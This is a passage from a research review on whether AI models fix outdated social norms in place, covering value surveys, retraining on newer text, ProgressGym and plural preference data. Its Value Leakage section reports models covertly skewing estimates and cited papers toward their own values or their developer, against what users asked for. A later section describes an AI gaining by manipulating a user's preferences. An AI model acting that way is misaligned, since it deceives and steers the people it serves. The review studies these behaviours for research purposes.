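Randomised trials lasting years would be the best way to fill these gaps. Qiu and colleagues suggest that AI companies could run them on their own chatbots, and that outside researchers could use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers. Velez and colleagues have shown that people will use an experimental chatbot for three months if researchers pay them.

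Even with such trials, a clear answer could take a long time. The closest precedent is research on whether recommendation systems trap social media users in echo chambers, where they mostly see views they already hold. Qiu and colleagues note that some experiments and observational studies have found this effect, others have found the opposite, and systematic reviews have not settled the question.

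A trial to test for lock-in would randomly assign groups of users to models with different default norms and survey their views outside the chatbot. It would measure both the average opinion and the spread of opinion within each group, and continue the surveys after people stopped using the models. To test whether the effects carry over to later models, the researchers would train new models on what each group had written and check whether their defaults were further apart than those of the original models.

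## Measuring whether a model's norms lag behind society

Such trials would need a way to tell how old a model's default norms are. One method is to ask the model survey questions and find the year in which people's answers were most like its own. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) applied this method to four recent models, using more than two decades of data from the World Values Survey. The survey has asked people around the world many of the same questions since 1981.

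Snapshot alignment is how closely a model's estimates of a country's attitudes match that country's latest survey. Change alignment is how well the model reproduces the direction, size and timing of changes in those attitudes between surveys. A model can have snapshot alignment without change alignment. In *ChronoCulture*, Llama-3.3-70B gave similar estimates of Canadian attitudes to abortion for 1999 and 2022, although those attitudes had shifted markedly.

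### From survey answers to a map

Daryani and colleagues chose 40 countries that took part in the survey's latest wave and in at least two of the three before it. That gave them 134 national surveys from about 1999 to 2023. They tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash in four steps:

1. Take ten survey questions, on subjects such as the importance of God, national pride, trust in other people, and whether abortion and homosexuality are justifiable.
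2. Ask the model what share of a population would choose each answer, repeat this ten times and average the results.
3. Describe the population in three ways: as "a population of adults", as adults living in a named country, and as adults living in that country in the year of a particular survey.
4. Convert the answers into a position on the Inglehart–Welzel map, the map of traditional–secular and survival–self-expression values that Tao and colleagues used for older GPT models.

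The ten questions produce 13 scores, because one question asks which qualities children should learn and four of those qualities count separately. A country's position on an axis is

(1/K) Σ sₖ (mₖ − μₖ) / σₖ

Here K is the number of scores on that axis (eight for the first and five for the second), and mₖ is the country's mean answer on item k. μₖ and σₖ are the mean and standard deviation of answers to that item for everyone surveyed, and sₖ is set to +1 or −1 so that a higher number always means more secular or more self-expressive.

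For example, people rate homosexuality from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable), with an overall mean of 3.58 and a standard deviation of 3.21. If a model's estimate for some country averages 5.2, the score is 0.5, because 5.2 is about half a standard deviation above the mean. This is one of five scores, so it moves the country 0.1 towards self-expression. The same calculation on the survey's own results puts the average country 0.40 from the centre of the map.

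Asking for the full distribution of answers detects changes that asking for only the most common answer would miss. In 1996, 70.1% of Bangladeshis surveyed called army rule a very bad way to govern. In 2018, only 38.9% did, but "very bad" was still the most common answer. *ChronoCulture* found that the most common answer stayed the same in 68.2% of the shifts it studied.

### How old the default picture is

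When the prompt named a country, all four models placed it fairly close to its latest survey results. When the prompt described only "a population of adults", their answers were 0.49 to 0.62 away from the average country's true position. Those answers most resembled the ones the same models gave for Argentina, Uruguay or Taiwan.

Daryani and colleagues dated a model's picture of a country by taking its answer to the prompt that named the country but no year, then finding the survey closest to that answer. They call the year of that survey the implicit anchor, and the lag is the time between it and the country's latest survey. They measured the lag only for the 36 countries whose values had changed appreciably. The last column of the table gives the median share of real change that each model reproduced in the ten countries with the steadiest trends.

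| Model | Distance from latest survey | Countries closest to latest survey | Average lag, years | Average lag, waves | Share of change reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.153 | 56% | 4.5 | 0.67 | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.177 | 36% | 7.0 | 0.97 | 45% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.193 | 42% | 6.0 | 0.89 | 58% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.238 | 58% | 4.7 | 0.69 | 68% |

Lags varied a lot between countries. For Gemini and Qwen the median was zero, so a minority of countries with long lags account for the whole average.

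Random error also inflates these figures. A lag can't be negative, because no survey is later than the latest one, so errors in a model's estimates can only make it look older. Picking one of each country's surveys at random would select the latest 30% of the time and give an average lag of 1.2 waves. Claude's results are not clearly better than that, since the 95% confidence interval for its lag runs from 0.69 to 1.25 waves. On average, its answers were almost the same distance from the latest survey (0.180) as from the one before (0.184), and clearly further from the oldest surveys (0.295). The method can therefore show that Claude's default picture doesn't date from around 2000, but it can hardly distinguish 2012 from 2018.

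The direction of the errors doesn't suggest a simple lag either. Nearly all the countries moved towards secular and self-expression values, so a model that was merely behind would place them too low on both axes. Claude, GPT and Gemini placed countries slightly too near the traditional end, by about 0.05. But Claude, GPT and Qwen placed them too far towards self-expression, by 0.04 to 0.12, which means they described people as more liberal than they were on the axis that includes tolerance of homosexuality.

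An earlier paper, *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025), looks more reassuring. It compared GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 with the last three survey waves and found the best match with the latest. Liu and colleagues suggest that present-day raters pull models towards present-day opinion. However, they tested only countries that the models represented well, and they apparently used the latest wave to choose them, which would favour that wave. Daryani and colleagues also found that the latest wave fitted best when they averaged distances over all countries, and they found a lag only when they dated the models' norms for each country separately.

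None of these figures covers the most recent years. Argentina's latest survey dates from 2017, so a model that describes Argentina as it was in 2017 counts as up to date. The World Values Survey had not released its next wave when *ChronoCulture* appeared in October 2026.

### Whether models follow change

The evidence on change is stronger than the evidence on lag. In the ten countries with steady trends, every model reproduced clearly less than the full change. In the four countries whose values had barely changed, every model showed more change than the surveys did, though four countries are too few for a firm conclusion. A model that applies much the same moderate drift to every society would produce both errors.

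Daryani and colleagues tested whether models date a country's changes correctly. They compared each step in a model's account of a country, such as its movement from 2005 to 2012, with the country's real step over the same period. Then they assigned the model's steps to the wrong periods and compared again. If the model's timing was right, the match should get worse, but it did so reliably only for Gemini. Qwen reproduced the most change in the steady countries but showed no sign of timing it correctly.

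Including the year of the latest survey in the prompt changed no model's average distance from that survey by more than 0.01. *ChronoCulture*, which compared six models with surveys from 72 countries, found that adding a date improved between 20% and 44% of estimates, depending on the model, and worsened a similar share. Naming an old year helped where opinion had changed most, but naming a recent one brought little benefit.

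This makes it less likely that a user can get current norms just by asking for them. In the worked example with three periods, naming the latest period doubled the model's approval of the practice, but real models respond much less. Daryani and colleagues add that a model may still contain the information even if a date isn't enough to bring it out. Kocur's Polish models, for example, changed their spelling when given sample passages but not when given a dated heading.

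Results also depend on the subject. For large shifts in opinion, the models in *ChronoCulture* got the direction right 82% to 94% of the time on family and personal life, but only about half the time on democracy and social inequality. They also described large shifts less accurately outside Western countries. A model might therefore reflect new ideas of what counts as a family but miss changes in what people expect from a government.

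Reproducing reversals is a harder test because a model can't pass it by extending the general trend. The surveys showed clear reversals in India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea and Zimbabwe. Daryani and colleagues counted a reversal as reproduced if the model's path turned by at least 120 degrees at the right survey and covered at least half the real distance around the turn. Only four of the 24 combinations of country and model met both criteria. Claude's path for Zimbabwe turned at the right survey but covered only 19% of the real distance.

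Seven of the 24 paths turned by at least 120 degrees, regardless of the distance they covered. Chance alone would produce about eight, since two steps in random directions differ by that much a third of the time. So there is little sign that the models capture these reversals, although six countries are too few to be sure. Another 20 countries had paths too uncertain to classify.

The map also has gaps. If a country was missing one of the 13 scores in some surveys, the researchers left that score out for the country in all of them, which affected nine countries. Egypt, Turkey and Peru have no scores for abortion or homosexuality, two of the norms where a lag would matter most.

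### Describing a norm and acting on it

All these prompts asked a model to estimate what other people think. A model could describe Jordanian opinion perfectly and still apply different norms when a Jordanian asks for advice. Asking the model about its own values would not reliably reveal those norms either. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared answers to a standard values questionnaire with choices in concrete scenarios and found only a modest correspondence, in people as well as in models. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) found across 4,941 scenarios that models often wrote dialogue that departed from their stated values, even when they reasoned about those values first.

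*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to detect when a model's own values influence its practical answers against the user's wishes. This leakage is covert if the model doesn't disclose the influence. The researchers collect many responses to two prompts that differ in one detail that shouldn't affect the answer, then compare the two sets of responses.

In one task, the user wants an accurate estimate of something obscure, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentions a bet that sends money to a good cause if the estimate falls on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it falls on the other. The threshold is the model's median estimate without the bet, so an unbiased model's estimates should fall on the good side half the time. If p is the share of estimates on the good side, the bias is 2(p − 0.5).

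Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Claude Opus models scored about 0.8, meaning around 90% of their estimates favoured the good cause. GPT-5.6 scored 0.16. In one case, an estimate below 40 million favoured the good cause. A summary of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning begins with a resolution to ignore the bet, but the estimate then falls from 54 million to 48, 41 and finally 36 million. Qwen often wrote explicitly in its reasoning that it was aiming for the good side.

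Another task more closely resembles how a norm might reach users. In it, a user with a job offer asks only for research on how much interesting work matters. Claude Fable 5 cited a paper on how employees can make a dull job more interesting in 50% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but in 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. The bias was in which papers the model cited, so a reader who checked every reference would still miss it. GPT models showed no similar bias toward OpenAI in this task. But when users asked GPT-5.5 to choose between two leisure activities at random, how often it picked an activity correlated at 0.82 with its stated liking for that activity.

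Betley and colleagues caution against ranking models by these results because they developed most of the tasks on Claude. When a model shows no bias, they also can't tell whether it lacks the value or has it but doesn't express it in its answers. That distinction matters less for lock-in, since a dated norm can't lock people in if it never affects an answer.

None of their tasks involved a dated norm, but the same design could test for one. A mother could ask for research on whether moving house harms children, mentioning a husband in one version of the prompt and a wife in the other. If the model gave the mother with a wife more discouraging studies, it would be applying a norm that might never appear in its survey answers.

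### Advice on real dilemmas

*Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment* (Kostiuk, Enevoldsen and colleagues, 2026) tested the advice that models give on everyday dilemmas. The 3,023 dilemmas came from a popular Danish radio programme in which three guests advise listeners. In one, a listener's boyfriend mentions seeing his ex-girlfriend only when asked. The models received each dilemma as a normal request for help and answered in their own words. Other language models then listed the actions that the guests and the tested model had recommended or advised against, and matched those that were the same.

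The final score averages two measures. The first is the number of agreements divided by the total number of suggestions from both sides. The second is the share of agreements among only the actions that both sides mentioned. Scores ranged from 0.484 for Odin, a model from a Danish company, to 0.568 for a small Mistral model. If each suggestion can match only one other, the highest possible score is 0.75 rather than 1, because two identical answers score 0.5 on the first measure and 1 on the second.

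The ranking may partly reflect style. The small Mistral model gave shorter and vaguer advice than the larger one, and every suggestion that the guests didn't make lowers a model's score on the first measure. The guests also speak in public, so they may avoid unpopular opinions. Kostiuk and colleagues haven't checked whether their final scores agree with people's judgements of how well the advice fits Danish norms.

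The programme's age is its most useful feature for measuring lag. It has kept the same format since 2003, so researchers could check whether a model's advice is closer to that of recent guests or earlier ones. The published scores don't show this because they pool all the years. Early episodes would be scarce in such a comparison, because many lack the written summaries that the original researchers used to find the dilemmas.

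### Norms that auditors overlook

Bender and colleagues objected in 2021 that bias audits require someone to know in advance which social categories matter, and that most audits started from categories protected by US law, such as race and gender. Their example of a shifting norm was the #MeToo movement, which challenged sexual behaviour that many people had treated as normal or as the woman's fault. Before the movement, few auditors would have thought to test whether a model treated such behaviour the same way.

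The objection is strongest for surveys that measure change. A question has to stay the same for decades to reveal a trend, so the surveys that could show which period a model's norms match leave out the newest norms. For example, none of the ten questions behind the map is about sexual harassment.

Collecting dilemmas from the public partly answers this objection, because the people who write in decide what counts as a problem. An auditor who collected new dilemmas every year would find some new norms without having to predict them. But editors choose which letters to broadcast, and some people never write in. An audit can therefore show that a model is behind on a particular norm, but not that it is up to date on all of them.

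Bender and colleagues also warned that the measuring tools may be biased, citing a program that rated text as more toxic when it mentioned certain identities. This concern has grown because Betley and colleagues and Kostiuk and colleagues both used language models to classify or match answers. If the judging model has the same dated norm as the model it judges, it may miss that norm, so people need to check a sample of its decisions.

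### What a repeatable audit needs

An audit for lock-in has to track models over years, which requires dated survey answers from people for comparison. International surveys are too infrequent for models that developers replace several times a year. Smaller annual surveys could supply data between them if they kept a core of old questions and added new ones as norms emerged. The measure of lag should also allow a model to be ahead of the public, so that random error isn't always counted as lag.

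Evaluators should ask each new model the same questions they asked its predecessors. *The Moving Target* (2026) ran the same trustworthiness benchmarks on successive generations of open models. Scores changed by 8 percentage points on average, compared with about 2 expected from chance, and nearly half the changes were for the worse. Evaluators likewise can't assume that a newer model has more current norms.

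Keeping the same model available for repeated tests is difficult. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) returned to four models for a second round of fairness tests, but the provider still offered only one of them under the same name. A model may also change while its name stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes how Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

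Auditors also need to know how much a model's answers vary when nothing has changed. In 2023 research, versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 contradicted their own earlier answers 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. An audit should repeat its questions on the same day and report the smallest change it could detect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* finds that earlier tracking studies failed to do this.

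The audit should record the default answer first, then the answers to prompts that name a year, a country or an opposing view. If these prompts change the answer less from one version to the next, that would be an early warning of lock-in, even if the default stayed the same.

Finally, the audit should give models ordinary tasks, such as drafting a school form, advising on a family quarrel or choosing research for a worried parent, and vary only the detail that would matter under an outdated norm. Auditors should keep some of these tasks private. Otherwise, a developer could correct the model's behavior on the published tasks and leave the norm in place everywhere else. Kutasov and colleagues found a similar problem when training on near-copies of a test fixed little beyond that test.

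## Teaching a model to follow moral change

When an audit finds outdated norms in a model, developers can train it on newer text. This keeps the model's facts and vocabulary fairly current, but norms are harder to update, partly because old text stays in the training mixture and partly because somebody has to decide which changes of opinion the model should adopt.

### Retraining on newer text

*Mind the Gap* (Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues, 2021) compared pairs of language models with the same design and amount of training text. In each pair, one model's text ended in September 2017, while the other's included articles from 2018 and 2019. Both models then predicted other articles from those two years. The researchers measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 20 means a model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words.

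On the largest news collection, the older model's perplexity was 16% higher, and the gap widened over the two years. On another collection, its perplexity was 110 for words that had recently become common, compared with 22 for all words. It also poorly predicted "MeToo" and "BlackLivesMatter", the names of movements that were changing norms at the time.

A version of the older model with 60% more parameters got worse on newer text just as fast, and by late 2019 the smaller, up-to-date model outperformed it. Continual training on new articles cut the older model's perplexity on new words from 110 to 66 but also made the model worse at predicting older text.

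The older model could also pick up a new word from its prompt. Perplexity averaged 695 on a new word's first appearance in an article and 76 on its second, if the first was still in the model's context window. A chatbot that searches the web gets a similar benefit without retraining, but only when it searches, and few people would ask it to look up a familiar concept such as family.

Developers can prevent most of the forgetting by mixing old text with the new, a method called replay. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on a web crawl from May 2013, then updated it with 113 later monthly crawls. Their best general recipe drew half of each update from the new month and half from all the earlier ones. The resulting model nearly matched seven models trained from scratch about two years apart, while using 2.6 times less computation. *Continual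 Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey of such methods, describes similar success with a small share of old text in models with up to 10 billion parameters.

Replay has a drawback in areas that change quickly. The table shows each method's loss on text from around the time of the update, relative to a model trained on all the months at once. Lower values are better.

| Test text | New text only | Half older text | Equal share for every month so far |
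|---|---|---|---|
| Maths questions and answers | 0.030 | −0.008 | −0.025 |
| Programming questions and answers | 0.045 | 0.065 | 0.087 |
| Documentation for PyTorch, a newer software library | −0.002 | 0.032 | 0.119 |

Training on old text helps a model with maths, where a good answer from 2013 is still good, but hurts it with PyTorch, where old instructions may no longer work. Changing moral norms are probably more like PyTorch. But a developer can't easily retrain a model on the old maths and leave out the old norms, because the same web pages often contain both lasting facts and dated attitudes.

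A new crawl also contains a lot of old writing. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (Öncel, Ali and colleagues, 2026) updated six open models with web text collected after their training cutoffs. Only about 30–40% of the web addresses in those crawls were new. The crawler had visited the rest before, though those pages may have changed since. Developers have a reason to keep these repeats, because the collection's creators found that removing duplicates across crawls lowered the quality of the text.

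After the update, five of the six models did better on questions about recent news. Five also improved on questions about events from before their cutoffs, which Öncel and colleagues attribute mainly to the repeated pages. Such repetition is useful for facts, but it would also teach a model its old norms again.

The improvements were also uneven. On true-or-false questions about recent events, the model that gained most corrected 25% of its answers but changed another 13% from right to wrong. Models with more pretraining for their size tended to learn less, although one Llama model was an exception and the models also differed in other ways. Preference optimisation then reduced the gains in one model and increased them in another, so pretraining on newer text doesn't guarantee a more up-to-date assistant.

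These studies measured text prediction, facts and general abilities. The same methods would probably change a model's norms more slowly. Once a country has a new prime minister, almost nobody writes that the old one is still in office, but people may keep defending an old norm for decades. New text therefore includes support for both the old norm and the new one.

Some of the new text may come from models that still default to the old norm. In the worked example with three periods, the default answer changed once new text amounted to 30% of the original corpus. If such a model wrote a third of the new text, the change would require new text amounting to about 63% of the original corpus.

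### Learning from nine centuries of text

Progress alignment is a more ambitious approach, in which a model learns how moral views change as well as what they are now. *ProgressGym* introduced the idea, along with data and tests for it. The data are 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022, mainly books and legal documents. The researchers continued the pretraining of two Llama 3 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, separately on each century's text. This produced 18 models, one of each size for each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first. Each model stands in for the people of its century.

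To compare the values of two models, the researchers ask both of them thousands of questions about moral dilemmas, values and worldviews, and summarise each model's answers as 19 numbers. They then calculate the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 when the numbers are in the same proportions. There are three tasks:

- In Follow, an AI model learns each century's preferences in turn. It scores higher the closer its values are to those of the current century's historical model.
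- In Predict, it receives the same information, but similarity to later centuries counts for more.
- In Coevolve, the AI also influences the simulated people. In each round, the researchers train the simulated people on answers from the next century's historical model, which represents ordinary moral change, and then on the AI's answers. The score depends on how close the simulated people come to the values of later centuries.

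The paper tests two kinds of algorithm. Let ωₙ be the preferences of century n, recorded as +1 or −1 for each pair of possible answers, and let A be an ordinary training method such as RLHF or DPO. A lifelong algorithm simply repeats the training every century:

θₙ = A(θₙ₋₁, ωₙ)

Here θₙ is the AI model after century n. This is the iterative version. In the independent version, training restarts from the original model each time.

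An extrapolative algorithm replaces the current preferences with a forecast. The first-order version assumes that the latest change will repeat, and looks one century ahead:

ω̃ₙ₊₁ = ωₙ + (ωₙ − ωₙ₋₁)

The second-order version fits a parabola through the last three centuries and looks two ahead:

ω̃ₙ₊₂ = 6ωₙ − 8ωₙ₋₁ + 3ωₙ₋₂

(The paper's main text and its theorem differ by one order on the general rule. These formulas follow the theorem.) The sign of the forecast determines which answer is preferred, and its size determines how many copies of that comparison go into the training data, up to five.

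This can go badly wrong even in a simple case. Suppose people rejected a practice two centuries ago, accepted it a century ago and still accept it. The three values are −1, +1 and +1. A parabola through those points is already falling by the present, and the second-order forecast is 6 − 8 − 3 = −5. The algorithm would therefore train the model to reject the practice as strongly as the method allows.

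The table gives the scores with DPO, using the iterative version where the paper reports both.

| Algorithm | Follow (maximum 8) | Predict (maximum 45) | Coevolve (maximum 45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifelong | 7.03 | 31.68 | 36.65 |
| First-order extrapolation | 6.95 | 31.33 | 36.54 |
| Second-order extrapolation | 6.68 | 30.07 | 38.96 |

With DPO, forecasting made the models slightly worse at prediction, the task it was designed for. Only second-order forecasting helped, and only in Coevolve. With RLHF, second-order extrapolation gave the best results on Follow and Predict, but scores on Follow ranged from 0.58 to 6.75. The paper says that large drops usually occurred when repeated training broke a model's ability to follow instructions, so the RLHF scores partly measure how much each method damaged that ability. It describes all these results as exploratory.

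The historical models are a more basic weakness. Llama 3 had already learned from modern text, and another language model had cleaned the old documents and put them into modern English. When asked about God and the king, the larger thirteenth-century model gave an answer that might have come from a modern encyclopedia: in many monarchies "the King is often considered to be appointed by God".

On some groups of questions, the models for all nine centuries gave similar answers. An AI that never updated might therefore do well on Follow too, but the published results don't include one for comparison. The paper acknowledges that the historical models reflect past values only to a limited extent, and that the texts are overwhelmingly in English.

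*ProgressGym* describes its approach as neutral about the direction of moral progress, but its scoring for Predict and Coevolve gives more credit for resembling later centuries. In its corpus, religious content peaked in the sixteenth century and later fell sharply, so the same benchmark built in 1600 would have rewarded an AI for becoming more religious.

Extrapolation also cannot produce a new moral idea, since it only adjusts preferences between answers that somebody has already written. The paper suggests that AI systems could instead help with moral philosophy, which might supply new concepts.

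*AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), a survey, places this work in a growing literature on alignment that continues after training. It also describes a proposal by Klassen and colleagues (2024) to judge a system by how well it satisfies everyone over a whole course of events, which would let the system favour one party now and another later. Qiu, who led the ProgressGym project, later studied the feedback loop in the mathematical model of lock-in between an AI and its users.

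### When people change their answers

Following moral change requires data on how people's judgements change, but those judgements are less stable than the methods above assume. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, including a patient's number of dependent children, years on the waiting list, past violent crimes and expected years of life gained.

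Each session had 60 of these choices, and people could take part in up to five sessions over about two weeks. Six of the choices appeared twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the features shuffled so that people wouldn't recognise them. The analysis covers the 404 people who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks.

On average, people departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the choice. They were most consistent when nearly every feature favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the features conflicted. People who weighed more features were also less consistent.

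The researchers also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session, then checked how often the models from different sessions agreed. Agreement fell only slightly as the time between sessions increased (a correlation of −0.12).

This instability affected AI models trained on the answers. Keswani and colleagues grouped people by how consistent their answers and fitted models were. For small neural networks each trained on one person's choices, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher in the least consistent group than in the most consistent. A version of GPT-2 trained on everyone's choices had a smaller gap of 5 points, but it made more errors than the personal models in every group.

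Some of this follows from the definitions, since nobody can reliably predict an answer that the same person gives differently an hour later. Random answers would also make the fitted models disagree between sessions, even if the person's values stayed the same. There is better evidence of real change in how the network performed when the researchers trained it on one session and tested it on later ones. For the least consistent group, its error rate rose significantly over time for three of the four starting sessions, which wouldn't happen if the answers were equally random throughout.

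Even when people's choices really change, researchers can't tell why from the choices alone. About half the participants gave fairly stable answers but relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case a model should learn from their later answers. Or they may have become tired and stopped reading the details, in which case the earlier answers are better. The records of who chose which patient fit both explanations, so Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need to ask people for their reasons as well as their choices.

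The participants were laypeople making hypothetical decisions over days, so the results don't show how quickly moral views change over years. But they do give a baseline for ordinary inconsistency, which could explain why a personal assistant's user now answers one moral question in ten differently.

Averages over many people are more reliable. If 80% of people approve of something and a random tenth of answers are reversed, a survey will show 74% approval, and 74% again the next year if nothing has changed. A clear change in the average is therefore good evidence that opinion has changed, though not that people had good reasons for changing their minds.

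### Which changes a model should follow

The argument for following moral change begins with past mistakes. Majorities in many societies accepted slavery, and most of them presumably thought their norms were sound. Present majorities have no obvious guarantee against similar mistakes, so a model fixed to today's norms would probably preserve some moral errors. *ProgressGym* cites a 2015 article by the philosopher Evan Williams on the possibility that a moral catastrophe is going on unnoticed.

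This is a strong argument against freezing a model's norms, but a weaker one for adopting whatever norms come next, because a society that has made mistakes can make new ones. Slavery also works as an example because people now agree, judging by present standards, that abolition was right. People have no such standard for judging a change that has just begun.

Opponents also point out that someone may have caused the change. An AI system that follows people's changing values can itself gain by changing those values. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. When an AI system shows them to him anyway, he initially rates this at −100, but the theories turn him into a believer, and from then on he rates each one at +100. If the system's goal is to satisfy Bob's preferences as they are at each moment,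 its best plan over more than two steps is to convert him.

Fixing the target at the start avoids that incentive but creates the opposite problem, which the paper calls reward lock-in. Its example is a therapy chatbot trained to satisfy the initial preferences of its user, Charlie. If Charlie at first endorses unhealthy ways of thinking, the chatbot may keep encouraging them when he would otherwise have begun to question them.

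The paper compares eight ways of deciding whose preferences count when a person changes. Each either permits influence that seems wrong or is so cautious that it would have the AI do nothing in many situations. The ratings alone can't determine which influence is acceptable, because the same ratings can fit different stories. Bob's ratings could also describe, for example, someone who dislikes exercise until a coach gets them started, and in that story the influence can look desirable.

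Stable values can also protect people. If most of a society turned against a minority, an assistant that followed public opinion would turn against it too. Adaptive alignment has the same risk.

One reply draws on the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, whom Tomašev and colleagues cite. He argued in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) that a person whose values change should be guided by a weighted combination of their past, present and expected future values, rather than by their values at any single moment. A sudden change, whether from manipulation or a passing mood, would then only partly shift the result.

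But somebody must choose the weights and forecast the future values. If an AI helps to shape those values, it can influence the forecast. Pettigrew's proposal concerns one person's choices, and applying it to a society raises the further question of how much weight to give people who have died or aren't yet born.

Another reply is that a model should respond to the reasons for a change in moral views instead of its direction. If people reject a practice because they have learned that it causes suffering, the model should take account of that discovery, even while few people know about it. It shouldn't follow a change caused by a propaganda campaign, however many people are persuaded. This approach explains why abolition was progress without assuming that later views are better. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues similarly that updating a model's values faster isn't enough, and that revision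 must also be able to change the framework in which people understand those values.

Judging reasons requires standards, which may themselves be out of date. *The Specification Trap* raises this problem against proposals to settle conflicts between values by using higher-level preferences, since those preferences are also values that people disagree about. A model also learns what counts as a good reason from the same corpus that it learned the old norm from.

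### One case: support for army rule

In *ChronoCulture*'s survey data from Bangladesh, the share of answers calling army rule "very bad" fell from 70.1% in 1996 to 38.9% in 2018. If a student there asks an assistant whether army rule would be acceptable, the assistant can report these figures accurately under any of the views above, but its default answer would depend on which view it follows.

| View | What the assistant would do |
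|---|---|
| Keep the earlier norm | Say that army rule is unacceptable, as most people thought in 1996 |
| Follow current opinion | Treat the question as open, since "very bad" is still the most common answer but no longer a majority |
| Extrapolate the trend | Treat strong opposition as a fringe view, since a straight line puts it at 7.7% by 2040 |
| Combine past, present and future | Give an answer that depends on the weights |
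| Respond to reasons | Find out why people changed their minds before changing its answer |

Extrapolation does worst here. The assistant would adopt a view that hardly anyone holds yet, only because opinion has been moving toward it. The assistant could then help make the forecast come true by repeating that view to millions of people.

Combining the values of different times gives less guidance than it seems to. Weighting 1996 and 2018 equally puts strong opposition at 54.5%, a narrow majority. Adding the forecast for 2040 with the same weight returns the figure to 38.9%, the current level. The combined figure matches current opinion whenever the trend is a straight line and the past and future have equal weights.

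Keeping the earlier norm gives the answer most supporters of democracy would want. But an assistant following the same rule in 1996 would have defended whatever Bangladeshis had believed a generation before, including norms about women and minorities that those supporters would reject. People who favour this rule usually have particular norms in mind, such as basic rights, and they need an argument for those norms that doesn't depend on how old the norms are.

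The reasons view comes closest to what a thoughtful adviser would do. If opinion changed because Bangladeshis had seen elected governments steal public money, the assistant should discuss that experience with the student and point out that it doesn't show generals would steal less. If it changed because younger people knew less about life under army rule, the assistant could describe that life and keep its default answer. To do either, the assistant would need to know why opinion changed, but the survey recorded only which answer people chose.

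## Public input, plural answers and revisable rules

Developers have no reliable rule for deciding which moral changes a model should follow. Some researchers and companies have therefore turned to the practical questions of whose values go into a model and how easily people can revise them later.

### Choosing what goes into the corpus

Developers usually collect as much of the web as they can and then filter out what looks harmful, which can also remove some groups' writing. Bender and colleagues wanted developers to choose what to include and to seek out communities that the internet underrepresents. They took inspiration from efforts to decolonise education, which turned to oral histories because colonial views dominate the written record. They also warned of "documentation debt", which builds up when a dataset is undocumented and too large to document afterwards. They recommended budgeting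 for documentation from the start and collecting only as much text as that budget covers.

This rule would shrink modern corpora enormously if documenting text meant reading it. At 20,000 tokens an hour, one person would need about 675,000 working years to read the 27 trillion tokens in the German and English corpus mentioned earlier. Its developers listed their sources, which is a more practical way to document it. They also added extra German text, which is a form of deliberate inclusion but doesn't by itself bring in Germans who seldom write.

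### Preference data from five countries

Developers can more easily choose whose values go into preference data, because they recruit and pay the people who supply it. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes Community Alignment, an open dataset from Meta. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, 66% of them in languages other than English. An older Anthropic dataset has 169,352 comparisons by 115 people, all in English.

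The Meta team also surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the same five countries. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as one for travel recommendations, and chose among four answers to each. Most of the requests tested one of the two dimensions on the Inglehart–Welzel map. Two answers leaned towards opposite ends of the dimension, one was balanced, and the fourth was a Llama model's ordinary answer.

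The researchers then had 21 models generate their own answers to the same requests. Nearly all the models' English answers leaned towards secular and self-expression values. By the researchers' measure, these answers matched only 41% of people's preferences. The remaining people were either more traditional or more concerned with security than every model. The main analysis leaves out cases where people chose Llama's ordinary answer, so it may understate how often people were satisfied with a default answer.

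Ordinary preference data can't easily correct this mismatch, because raters can choose only among the answers they see. When the researchers sampled sets of four answers from the same model, an average of only 15% of these sets included a traditional answer. Asking a model to write four answers at once "that represent diverse values" raised the average to 60%.

To test whether the extra variety helps training, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models towards each end of both dimensions. Models trained on ordinary answers, even answers from 21 different models, expressed the chosen value better than the original model about as often as chance would predict. Models trained on the varied answers beat the original about 70–90% of the time. GPT-4o picked the preferred answers and judged the results, so the experiment shows that a model can learn a value from varied answers, but not how well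 it would learn from people's less consistent choices.

This method can offer raters only values that the model learned in training. If a norm emerged after the model's training cutoff, none of the four answers is likely to express it. Letting raters write a missing answer themselves would help.

Even a perfect sample would go out of date, so a developer would have to repeat the data collection regularly. This seems affordable. Meta's annotators earned $28 to $90 an hour, so if each comparison took five minutes, their total pay would have been between about $0.5 million and $1.7 million. Annotators also explained their choice in 44% of the comparisons. If annotators in later rounds did the same, developers could look for the reasons behind a change in opinion. Ordinary surveys seldom record those reasons.

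Community Alignment covers only five countries, though it covers some of them in depth. *PLURAL* (2026), a newer global dataset, has about 18,000 examples each for India and Brazil. Community Alignment has 53,988 for India and 32,648 for Brazil, even after *PLURAL*'s developers excluded all prompts not written by its annotators.

### Three kinds of plural answer

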